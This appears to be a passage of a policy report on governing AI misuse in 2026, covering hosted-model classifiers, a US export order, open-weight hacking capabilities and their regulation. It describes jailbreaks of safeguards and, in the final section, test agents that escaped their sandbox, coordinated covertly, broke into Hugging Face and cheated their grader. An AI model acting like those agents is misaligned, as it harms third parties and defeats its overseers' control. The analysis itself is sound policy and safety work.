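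Providers also have to choose between stopping a crime and gathering evidence of it. French police read EncroChat messages in secret, but a banned misuser learns immediately that the provider has found them. Delaying the ban would help prosecutors, but the company would be knowingly helping a hacker in the meantime. Some misuse is also hard to prosecute, since writing slanted articles under a false name is legal in many countries.

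A ban is only a nuisance to a spy in Moscow or Changsha, and a prison sentence is unlikely. Preventing misuse by such people therefore depends mostly on the provider's safeguards, which is why their strength became a national security question in 2026.

### Fable and Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic gave a model called Claude Mythos Preview only to a limited group of security teams and makers of critical software, through a programme called Project Glasswing, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. On 9 June the company released two versions of a successor, Claude Fable 5 for the public and Claude Mythos 5 for the vetted organisations. Anthropic said at the launch that both are the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has its cybersecurity safeguards lifted.

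Smaller AI systems called classifiers screen Fable 5 users' requests for cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and "distillation", the use of a model's answers to train a competing model. When a classifier flags a request, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user is told. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions in Anthropic's early data. Anthropic set the classifiers to flag many requests that are probably harmless, so that a request slightly past the boundary would still be far from dangerous.

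Wrongly flagging an honest user costs much less if the request goes to a weaker model than if it is refused. Suppose Fable 5 has ten million sessions a day, 1,000 of them by attackers, and its classifiers flag 99% of the attackers and 5% of everybody else. That is 990 attackers and about 500,000 honest users. If a slightly worse answer costs an honest user 50 cents, the mistakes cost 250,000 dollars a day, and the system is worth having if each flagged attack would otherwise have done at least about 250 dollars more damage. If a refusal cost each honest user 10 dollars, each flagged attack would have to have done at least about 5,000 dollars more damage.

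Before the launch, Anthropic paid outsiders to test the safeguards, and in more than 1,000 hours nobody found a universal jailbreak, meaning a method that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour. Britain's AI Security Institute made some progress towards one in a short test, and Anthropic expects that somebody will eventually succeed. In its September report, Anthropic found no malicious use of Fable or Mythos models apart from one case of distillation. All the other misusers in the report used weaker Claude models. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because Fable 5 was on sale for only about two of the months the report covers, and a provider can count only the misuse it notices.

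Vetted access creates new targets for hackers, because each organisation that receives Mythos 5 is another place from which someone could misuse it. One Russian-speaking criminal attacked about thirty AI companies in four days, trying to get a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. Anthropic says every attempt to reach the model failed, though the criminal did steal API keys from one AI vendor. Ngo got into American credit data in much the same way, through a partner that checked less carefully.

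OpenAI also restricted its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that OpenAI delayed the public launch and first gave the model only to vetted partners. According to *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026), the government wanted assurances that the safeguards on the model's cyber skills were robust. OpenAI's limit was thus a stage before general release, whereas Anthropic planned to keep two versions. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the process was not quite what the company considered "optimal".

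### The order of 12 June

Three days after Fable 5 and Mythos 5 came out, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep them from all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. The government had learned that researchers at Amazon had got Fable 5 to identify software flaws despite its safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* says the government's letter gave no details of the security concern.

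Anthropic switched off both models for everyone, Americans included, because the order applied immediately and the company had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time. A credit bureau has to identify its customers before selling to them, but a chatbot company usually has no reason to know anyone's citizenship. To obey the order without cutting off Americans, Anthropic would have needed identity documents from all its users.

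The government approved access to Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), but also raises more false alarms during ordinary programming. The company also promised the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, quick warnings about serious jailbreaks, and computing power for testing.

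In a letter that Reuters saw, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick listed conditions, including that Anthropic report malicious activity to the government. Sobhan reports that Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the restrictions. Bove (2026) reports that Lutnick also said publicly that officials had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests. Such alignment could mean much more than fixing a jailbreak.

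On the published evidence, the order prevented very little misuse. Anthropic found that other models, including Opus 4.8 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, but every model Anthropic tested could do that too, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5. So the added risk was close to zero, while customers around the world lost the product for more than two weeks. The government has not published its evidence, and it might have feared that the technique would lead to something worse. That fear could justify a few days of testing, but it doesn't explain why the order treated American citizens as safe users and Canadians as unsafe.

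Together with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, Anthropic has since proposed scoring each jailbreak on four criteria: how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. The Amazon technique would score low on the first. An agreed scale could help a government decide when to step in, although the companies drafting this one also sell AI models and have an interest in a high threshold for intervention.

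### Legal questions

The government never published the order or said which law it relied on. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* names the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely basis. That law lets the Commerce Department tell a company by private letter that it needs a licence for an activity that may involve the development of weapons of mass destruction. The department has often sent such letters to sellers of chips and chip-making equipment about particular Chinese buyers, but it had never used one against every foreigner in the world. Finding flaws in software is also not obviously a step towards a weapon of mass destruction.

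The order's effects extended well beyond Anthropic. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes it as the first known American export control on a particular frontier AI model. Under export law, letting a foreign employee use a controlled technology inside the United States can count as an export. A company that had built Fable 5 into its sales or coding software might therefore have broken the law whenever a foreign employee used that software, even if the employee didn't know it used Fable.

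The government's reason for choosing Anthropic is also unclear. The company had been in a dispute with the Pentagon since refusing to let the armed forces use its models for all lawful purposes, because it wanted exceptions for autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. The Pentagon had then declared it a supply-chain risk, which Anthropic was challenging in court. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, quotes the policy analyst Dean Ball, who could not tell whether the order was an attack on Anthropic or extreme caution about security, and called it "simply cartoonish". The security researcher Peter Girnus was less sympathetic, writing that Anthropic had advertised how dangerous its model was and "eventually a government takes you at your word." He also pointed out that the 1990s export controls on encryption had generally failed.

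A hosted model is easier to control than encryption software was, though, because a customer abroad can't keep a copy. The government stopped all use of Fable 5 within hours. Legal limits on such orders matter more when they can take effect that quickly. Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent and fair statutory process based on technical facts. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill, would give the Commerce Secretary a similar power, with time limits and a right to appeal.

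### When the safeguards blocked the defenders

In July 2026, safeguards on hosted models hindered Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, while it was under attack. An AI agent, later found to be a model that OpenAI was testing, had broken into the company's systems. The investigators wanted to use AI to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events.

The investigators first tried leading hosted models. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the analysis meant submitting large numbers of real attack commands and pieces of malicious code, which the providers' safeguards blocked. The investigators then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on their own machines. It helped them reconstruct the attack in hours instead of days. Running the model locally also kept the stolen passwords in the log inside the company, which would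 have been an advantage even if the hosted models had accepted the requests.

People who oppose limits on AI quickly cited the case. David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's adviser on AI, wrote that there was no reason to limit American models "on tasks that Chinese models handle without issue", Forlini reports. He is right about tasks like reading this log, because a misuser can download a tool that does them equally well. But the argument doesn't apply to skills that only the strongest models have, such as those Anthropic reserves for Mythos 5.

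Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, told Forlini that defenders can't use tools that refuse to look at malicious code or might flag their account during an attack. He said open models let his company work "without asking anyone's permission." His business depends on open models, but its disclosure is more cautious. In it, the company says the episode is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models" and advises other companies to have a capable model ready on their own computers before they need it.

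Better classifiers would solve only part of the problem, because a provider can't always tell an attacker from an investigator without knowing who is asking. Vetted access supplies that information, but only for organisations the provider has already checked. A company that discovers a break-in at the weekend can't wait for approval.

### Privacy, power and unequal access

Monitoring works only if the provider can read what people write. Anthropic now keeps all requests to its Mythos-class models, and the answers, for 30 days, even for business customers. It needs them to find attacks spread over many requests, like the Chinese campaign. It says that it will not train models on this data, that it logs all employee access to it, and that it deletes it after 30 days in almost all cases. Redwood's proposal is more open about the loss of privacy and says users should not expect requests to powerful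 models to be private, any more than emails to a contractor.

The June agreement adds to this burden. Anthropic has to report malicious activity to the American government, so it could give officials a customer's records if it finds them suspicious. *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*, by the consultancy Forrester, makes the general point that safety monitoring and possible government visibility are now "adjacent concepts". For a French or Indian company, that government is foreign. Customers who can't accept this can run an open-weight model themselves, but then no provider watches for misuse.

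Hosting also gives a few people a lot of power, as Howard warned. Anthropic now decides who may use Mythos 5 at full strength. The June order showed that a government can overrule that decision for everyone at once. Sobhan reports that some European lawmakers called this a "kill switch" and a reason for the EU to secure its own AI. If other countries respond by building or downloading models that no American provider can monitor, the order will have weakened the control it was meant to strengthen.

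Defenders don't all have the same access either. The members of Project Glasswing can search for flaws with the best tool available, while a small security firm in Brazil has to use a weaker one. There is a good argument for starting with large software makers, because when one of them repairs a flaw, everyone who uses the software is safer, including people without access to Mythos. But that does little for an organisation whose own system is under attack. Delangue wants "broad access to AI for every defender, everywhere", according to his statement quoted in Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). A provider can't offer that without also serving some attackers who pose as defenders, as the Chinese spies did.

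Scientists face a similar limit. For now, Fable 5 passes most biology and chemistry questions to Opus 4.8, so a cancer researcher usually gets the weaker model. Anthropic planned to give a few life scientists a version without those safeguards and to widen the group later.

Hugging Face had engineers who could run a large model on its own machines during an emergency. A hospital or town council usually has no such engineers, so refusals would hurt it more. Providers could reduce the harm by vetting the firms that such organisations call after a break-in. Foreign firms might still have to wait for the American government, since at the end of June Anthropic was coordinating with it over which partners abroad could have Mythos 5.

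## Downloadable AI models: what can be constrained after release

Hugging Face could use GLM-5.2 in its emergency because the model's maker, the Beijing company Z.ai, had published the weights in June 2026. Nobody could refuse the investigators' requests or close their account. Anyone else who downloads the model, including a ransomware gang, has the same freedom.

### What a developer gives up

The developer of a hosted model can read suspicious requests, ban the people who send them, repair weak safeguards and switch the model off. Once other people have the weights, the developer can do none of this to their copies. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) point out in *Beyond the Binary* that nobody can recall a model after its release. The developer can publish an improved version, but a misuser has no reason to install it. A downloaded model still has its trained refusals, but whoever holds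 the weights can undo them.

Release also makes misusers harder to punish. Anthropic noticed the Chinese espionage campaign because the attackers' requests passed through its computers, and X could link each Grok picture to an account. Someone who runs a model at home leaves no such record, so police have to start with evidence of the crime, such as stolen files or a ransom payment. Home-printed guns without serial numbers cause a similar problem.

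The permanence of downloadable models worries governments, but it is also part of what users want. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists the benefits: an organisation can keep its data on its own computers, adapt the model to its work, pay only for computing, and rely on a model that no provider can change or withdraw. Customers who lost Fable 5 for more than two weeks after the American government's order of June 2026 have good reason to value that last benefit. Some safety research also needs access to weights.

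### The letter and the reply

In July 2026, American officials were reportedly considering barring American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were "on the table", according to an article in Lawfare, a site on law and national security. The technology industry answered on 24 July with an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which Microsoft published. More than 230 companies and organisations have signed it. By August the signatories included OpenAI and Google, whose strongest models are hosted, but not Anthropic.

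The signatories concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because a developer loses control of them and modified copies are hard to trace. But they oppose prohibition. They argue that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of similar ability to find weaknesses first. They add that closed models are less safe than they look, because they can be stolen, can fail in ways outsiders never see, and become single points of failure if everyone depends on a few of them. They cite open-source software as the example to follow, since it supports most of the internet and anyone can check it for mistakes.

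That comparison only partly fits. When a volunteer finds a flaw in an open-source program, the project publishes a fix and users install it. If a volunteer finds that an open model is good at breaking into hospital computer systems, fixing the model doesn't help, because attackers will keep the old copy, so the hospitals have to fix their own systems.

The signatories also want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". That standard works for fraud, because a legislature can look at last year's losses, but an engineered pandemic would have to happen before its harms could be demonstrated.

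Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, replied on 27 July that his company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and he called those without dangerous capabilities a public good. His greatest fear is that an authoritarian government will build stronger models than America's, a danger that doesn't depend on whether anyone publishes the weights. His second concern is misuse. He accepts that open models may carry more risk of it, but argues that banning American businesses from using them would not address that risk, because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses."

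Amodei would instead require every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, to undergo safety tests before release, while exempting weaker models made by start-ups and universities. He also wants tighter limits on selling chips to China and action against industrial-scale distillation of American models.

He doubts the letter's claim about defenders. A strong model might let someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while defences against it would take years. He gives Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that hurried Covid-19 vaccines into production, as an example of the best case for defenders. He thinks people should test each model to settle the question instead of assuming the answer.

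Both sides have money at stake. Nvidia, which signed the letter, sells chips to people who run open models, while Anthropic sells access to hosted models that compete with free ones. Another Lawfare article repeats an Axios report in which a source close to the administration claimed that leading AI companies or their allies lobby for a ban on open-weight models every three to five months.

Each side is right about defence against a different harm. A software company can send a repair to millions of machines in a day, so a model that finds flaws can help defenders a great deal, as GLM-5.2 helped Hugging Face. Defence against disease is slower because nobody can vaccinate millions of people in a day. Despite what the publicity suggested, neither side wants a ban, but they disagree about whether a developer should have to pass a test before publishing a model.

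### Measuring the gap

If open models are far behind closed ones, releasing them adds little danger and everyone has plenty of warning. AISI measured the gap in July 2026 with two kinds of hacking test.

The first was a set of 70 short tasks that tested skills such as finding software flaws and breaking codes. The easiest 18 suit a technical person with little knowledge of security, and the hardest eight usually need an expert with ten years' experience. Each model got five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model four months older, at every level of difficulty. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open model, matched a closed model released five months before it.

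The second test was a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". An attack on it takes 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. On average over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI therefore puts the gap at four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

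The open models were also cheaper. At the developers' advertised prices, a full run on the simulated network cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. For a criminal who attacks thousands of small companies, the price difference could matter more than a few months of progress.

AISI's network had no security staff watching it, while real networks often do. On the other hand, AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, so it may have slightly underestimated them. The tests cover only hacking, not biology. The gap might also widen again. Two closed models released in April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest advances AISI had measured, and neither open model had caught up with them.

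The American government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also found in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) that the model was about as good at hacking as Opus 4.6. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious requests, even when the testers used publicly known jailbreaks. But it refused none of ten tasks that involved building an exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) when the testers stated no bad intention. It also answered more sensitive biology questions than the American models did. An attacker who doesn't state a malicious purpose would therefore get a lot of help even without changing the weights. CAISI notes that its results are a lower bound, because anyone running the model can also remove the refusals.

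In July the Chinese company Moonshot AI introduced a stronger open model, Kimi K3. The British and American institutes tested it together before its weights were released and published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They used ExploitBench, a benchmark built on 41 real flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code. The most serious result an exploit can achieve is letting the attacker run any program on the victim's machine. Kimi K3 achieved this for none of the 41 flaws, while the strongest closed models, with their safeguards switched off, achieved it for 20 on average.

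On the simulated network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, so it can sometimes take over a small, badly defended network by itself once someone has given it access.

### GLM-5.3

On 14 August Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which was much better than Kimi K3 at building exploits.

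*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article in the AI newsletter *The Batch*, suggested that the Kimi K3 tests were a sign that the alarm might exceed the threat. GLM-5.3's scores were less reassuring. The table gives the ExploitBench scores that Z.ai reported, which count partial progress towards an exploit as well as complete success.

| Model | Weights | ExploitBench score |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Open | 24.4% |
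| Kimi K3 | Open | 32.2% |
| GLM-5.3 | Open | 54.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed | 76.5% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Closed | 78.0% |

Z.ai ran these tests itself, but its scores for the two older open models almost equal those of the British and American testers, which makes the new figure easier to believe. CAISI had measured Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic considered too dangerous for general release in April, at 57.2%. An open model nearly matched that score within about four months.

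GLM-5.3 did about as well as Mythos 5 at finding flaws but worse at exploiting them. Baptista and Chen of Reuters report that it scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding and confirming flaws, against 83.8% for Mythos 5. In a timed test of building attacks, GLM-5.3 completed 105 tasks in two hours and Mythos 5 completed 181.

Z.ai more than doubled GLM-5.2's ExploitBench score by training it further on longer and more varied tasks, without training a new model from scratch. Other organisations with enough computing power could improve a published model in the same way, so tests on the day of release may understate what its weights will eventually make possible.

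Z.ai held back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards, and gave the model to selected partners first. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Reuters that as far as he knew, no Chinese laboratory had previously given safety as a public reason for such a delay. Z.ai argued that small security teams and open-source projects should have the tools that Anthropic reserves for vetted organisations. "An open world cannot have only open attack surfaces," it wrote, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*. Z.ai also acknowledged that it could not control how people used the weights after release.

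On 17 August OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open models with hacking skills near the state of the art would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". OpenAI's name is on the July letter. Z.ai published the weights on 28 August.

Anthropic published its own tests a month later. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time, while the same attacks failed against Claude models with safeguards. They concluded that the release significantly increased what malicious hackers could do, though they accept that defenders benefit too. Blanco (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3* that the model built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview.

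The second comparison is more important than the first. How often an open model's refusals fail matters mainly for careless misusers and for people who use the model through Z.ai's own service, because a determined attacker can remove the refusals.

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, replied on 6 October that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3 more than a month after its release. Blanco reports that Lambert thinks this weakens the case for prohibiting open models. The absence of attributed attacks is evidence against predictions of immediate disaster. It is weaker evidence that the model is safe, because an attacker who runs it privately leaves no log and victims seldom learn which tools an intruder used.

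Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute defended open models on grounds that don't depend on GLM-5.3 being harmless. She said the clearest argument for them is that they prevent a concentration of power, according to *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026). The security company Irregular found that GLM-5.3 could carry out some multistage attacks but broke its instructions in a separate evaluation, as Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*.

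### Compared with what?

Lambert's reply belongs to an older debate about marginal risk, the risk that open models add to what already exists. A chatbot that explains a disease, for example, adds little risk if a search engine explains it equally well. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues proposed that anyone who warns about open models should first identify the specific threat, the risk that exists without open models and the defences already in place. They should then give evidence of how much risk open models add and how hard it would be to defend against. The paper reviewed research on several kinds of misuse, including hacking and biological weapons, and found that it was not good enough to measure the added risk.

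Two years later, the evidence on hacking was still mixed. In the Axios article *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026), a ransomware analyst said that criminals no longer needed stolen API keys or jailbreaks, because they could run GLM-5.2 themselves to write phishing messages and fraud scripts. Another expert in the article said that much of the AI-written malware researchers had seen was not very good, and that criminals' skill with AI lagged behind their ambitions. The security researcher Joshua Saxe took the threat more seriously in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, and argued that people should stop concentrating on keeping attackers away from the very best models.

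A release's marginal risk depends on which model it is compared with. When Z.ai published GLM-5.3, attackers could already download Kimi K3, so the release added only the difference between the two, which was 22 points on ExploitBench. A developer could have covered the 30 points between GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 in ten three-point releases, and each would have looked harmless compared with the one before.

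Stopping a single developer also achieves little if a competitor publishes an equally good model a month later. A rule may therefore have almost no effect on misuse if it binds one laboratory, but could prevent a lot of it if it binds all of them. This is a reason for Amodei's view that testing has to be global to be effective. Competing releases also create an odd result under the FRONTIER Act, the House bill that counts help with weapons only if it is "not otherwise publicly available". Once a Chinese company has published a model that gives such help, an American model that gives the same help might no longer count as a risk.

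### Time to prepare

Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, argues in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that no government can permanently stop a dangerous capability from spreading. The cost of building the most advanced model keeps rising, but the cost of reaching any fixed level of ability, such as enough skill to help a novice attack a power grid, falls quickly after somebody first reaches it. Often, within a couple of years, a task that needed a world-class computing cluster can run on a gaming chip.

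She asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking. At first, inspectors could watch a few enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, since ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Inspections would become more intrusive and less effective.

She therefore wants governments to use the period between a capability's first appearance and its general spread, which she calls an "adaptation buffer". During that time, people know what criminals will soon be able to do and can prepare by training the staff of power and water companies, building the best AI into common security software, screening DNA orders, and stockpiling masks. A government can lengthen the buffer by delaying open releases or by forecasting dangerous abilities earlier. Z.ai's two weeks were a very short delay of this kind.

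AISI's results suggest a buffer of roughly four to seven months in hacking, compared with six to ten months in 2025. A hospital that needed nine months to replace an old computer system that a new model can break into would be exposed for two to five months. With the 2025 buffer, it would have been exposed for at most three months and might have finished a month early. In the time they had, vetted defenders found more than 10,000 flaws through Project Glasswing, but someone still had to write and install a fix for each one.

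Toner accepts that adaptation may fail. Progress could be so fast that several threats arrive together, or a new technique could suddenly make models that people have already downloaded much better at hacking. Z.ai's further training of GLM-5.2 came close to the second case. Adapting to biological threats is harder still, because a buffer of several months is too short to develop, test and distribute a vaccine. A government that relied on preparation alone would need a much longer buffer, or would have to keep the dangerous knowledge out of open models.

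### Constraints before release

Developers can remove dangerous material from the training data so the model never learns it. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues filtered text related to biological threats out of a small model's training data, then tried to teach it the missing knowledge with about 300 million tokens, or word fragments, of such text. The filtered model resisted this far longer than models that had only learned to refuse, and its other abilities did not suffer noticeably. But it could still use dangerous information if someone gave it documents containing that information.

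Filtering affects everyone who downloads the model, including people who know how to undo refusals. But it depends on the developer choosing to do it, and it also worsens the answers to a biologist's legitimate questions. Filtering is much less promising for hacking. GLM-5.3 became good at exploits because its developer trained it on programming and security tasks, and a developer can't filter out the skill of finding mistakes in code without making the model a worse programmer. Amodei mentions research by Anthropic and the company AE Studio on modular training as another promising way to make open models safer.

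Testing before release applies to every developer that the law covers, and it matters more for open models because their release can't be undone. Suppose a test misses a weakness that lets misusers do 1 million dollars of damage a week. If the provider of a hosted model notices and fixes it after three weeks, the loss is 3 million dollars. With an open model, the damage continues until the victims have protected themselves, and it reaches 52 million dollars if that takes a year. An essay in Tech Policy Press takes a similar view to Amodei's. It calls a ban on open models a terrible idea but argues that they should not be exempt from the duties to reduce risk that apply to closed models.

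American law can't force Z.ai or Moonshot to put their models through a test. Amodei thinks China might agree to limited cooperation on biological weapons, because a pandemic would hurt China too. The July letter's signatories might reply that until such an agreement exists, mandatory tests would slow American developers while people download Chinese models that were never put through them.

### Constraints on running the model

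After release, a misuser still needs to find the weights and a computer that can run them. Sites such as Hugging Face, where most people look for open models, can refuse to host a model. This stops people who won't look any further but does little to stop anyone else, as Civitai found with the image models it deleted. The weights of GLM-5.3 are 753 billion numbers. At one byte each, they fit on an ordinary hard drive and take about 17 hours to download over a home connection of 100 megabits a second.

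Running such a large model is harder because it needs several of the most powerful AI chips working together, and few criminals own those. Most would pay a company that runs open models for its customers, or rent the chips from a cloud provider and run their own copy.

A company that runs the model for its customers can screen requests, keep records and ban accounts almost as Anthropic or OpenAI can, even though it didn't make the model. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) opposes export controls but argues that firms which provide access to models are often the best placed to act. A rule for these companies would cover misusers who want the cheapest and easiest service, without limiting anyone else's freedom to download.

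A cloud provider that only rents out chips knows who is paying but usually doesn't see what the customer runs. It could check customers' identities, as credit bureaus must, and answer police requests afterwards. That would make some misusers easier to find, but the Experian case suggests that they would go to the least careful provider. Neither rule would affect a government's hackers, who have their own machines. Both will also become less effective as smaller models improve, because many open models already run on a single ordinary computer.

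Controls on chip exports affect the laboratories that train models and the states behind them. Toner considers them useless for stopping someone "from stacking 8 GPUs in their basement" (GPUs are the kind of chip that runs AI models), but she thinks they are more realistic as a limit on who can build the enormous clusters that train the most advanced models. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, similarly argues that export controls can still help, but only at the right points in the supply chain.

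Chip controls help against misuse only indirectly. If they slow down Chinese developers, criminals wait longer for a strong model to download, and the adaptation buffer grows. But the gap in hacking ability has shrunk since 2025, while controls were in place. Truth on the Market concludes that the controls have failed and should end. Amodei blames smuggling and distillation, which lets a laboratory do more with fewer chips, and wants both stopped. Lawfare reports that Dean Ball, now at OpenAI, and Lambert both think Kimi K3 is too good for distillation to be the whole reason.

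### Barring American firms from Chinese models

A ban on the use of Chinese models by American companies would be simple to enforce, since companies have addresses, lawyers and assets. But it would do almost nothing about misuse, because criminals would ignore it. Suppose the ban covered half of all legitimate use of these models and only 1% of misuse. The ratio of misuse caught to legitimate use caught in the targetedness formula would then be 0.02. If blocking a use removed all of its harm or value, the ban would be worthwhile only if the total harm from misuse were more than 50 times the total value of legitimate use.

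Supporters of a ban have other reasons, however. Lawfare lists worries about censorship and about sensitive data flowing to Beijing, and a Chinese developer might hide a weakness in a model. These dangers affect the companies that use the models, so a rule aimed at companies makes more sense against them. But data flows to China only if a company uses a Chinese provider's service, not if it runs the model on its own machines, as Hugging Face did. A rule limited to government agencies and critical infrastructure would cover the most worrying cases and spare most businesses.

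Some officials have also discussed holding companies liable for hosting Chinese models. This would apply to American sites and cloud providers, and would push their customers towards foreign ones. An article in Just Security argues that a ban on American open models probably wouldn't slow Chinese progress, and that governments, universities and start-ups abroad that can't afford to build their own models would turn to Chinese ones.

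### Whether weights are speech

If a government required a licence to publish weights, it would face the objection Daniel Bernstein raised against export rules on encryption, that the state may not make people get permission before they speak. An article in Lawfare argues that language models have a strong claim to count as "pure speech" because they are made from human expression and produce more of it. If courts agreed, a licensing law would have to pass strict scrutiny, the hardest test in American constitutional law. The government would need to prove the law served a compelling interest and restricted no more speech than necessary.

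Another Lawfare article takes the opposite view, citing the Bernstein ruling, which depended on people being able to read source code. Nobody can read 753 billion numbers that way. Publishing weights is perhaps closer to handing over a working machine, though a researcher who studies the weights to learn how the model works might disagree.

Vagle's *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (2026) accepts that the question is open but still recommends that any licensing system include First Amendment protections. The Supreme Court set out the standard protections in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case. A censor must decide quickly, must go to court to keep a film off the screen, and must prove there that the film is unprotected. The judges who sided with Bernstein found that the encryption rules lacked such protections.

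The FRONTIER Act meets part of this standard because its orders to suspend a release are temporary, but the company has to bring the appeal. If a court treated model weights as speech, it might require the government to go to court instead. Delay would do harm either way, since a wrongly blocked model can come out three months late and a wrongly published one can't be taken back.

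## Harm by AI systems with no human misuser

In the cases so far, a person wanted the harm, or at least wanted something the law forbids, and the argument for punishing misusers depends on there being such a person. In 2026, some AI agents, which are programs that use a model to carry out long tasks with little supervision, broke into companies and sent false information to police although nobody had asked them to. No person intended these acts, so they fall outside the definition of misuse.

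### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. In the test, ExploitGym, an agent must exploit a software flaw and retrieve a hidden code. To find out the most the models could do, OpenAI made them less likely to refuse and left out the classifiers that screen its public service (OpenAI, 2026). It meant the agents to work in an environment without open internet access.

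Some of the tasks may have been impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models. Agents that got stuck looked for answers elsewhere. They escaped through previously unknown software flaws, exchanged messages on an improvised board and divided up the work. They guessed that Hugging Face might store the solutions, and on 11 July they broke into its systems. Most of these agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never planned to release, but some ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

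The agents ran programs on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of one, copied a limited amount of private data and obtained credentials for the company's messaging system. Hugging Face found no sign that they had altered its public models. The agents also used other people's accounts on four other services, and by 19 July they controlled a research cluster at OpenAI.

All this gained the agents nothing on the test. Most of them already had the right code because they had found a way to cheat. They expected the grader to check their method too, but OpenAI's version did not.

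The agents wrote out their reasoning as they worked. One noted that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" and then returned to its goal. Another stopped because of similar doubts and resumed after a different agent posted "GO" on the message board. Some declined to take part.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, announced it on 16 July without knowing who was behind it, and reported it to law enforcement. Five days later, OpenAI said in its first statement that its own security team had discovered the activity. But ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* cites sources who told Reuters that OpenAI did not know about the attack until it was over. OpenAI's later timeline is consistent with both accounts. An internal alarm went off on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face's announcement, and the company connected the two events the next day.

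Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had earlier warnings. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. In early July, agents overloaded an internal service until it failed. Security staff rebuilt the service and the hacking tests resumed, but the people leading that response did not understand the significance of the message board.

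### What people had decided

OpenAI called the episode a "warning shot" in which agents took "dangerous actions that no human directed". It also said the incident should never have happened and that weaknesses in its own response contributed. Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told reporters "we strongly believe there was no malicious intent", according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. According to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), an AI safety group has since sued OpenAI over the breach.

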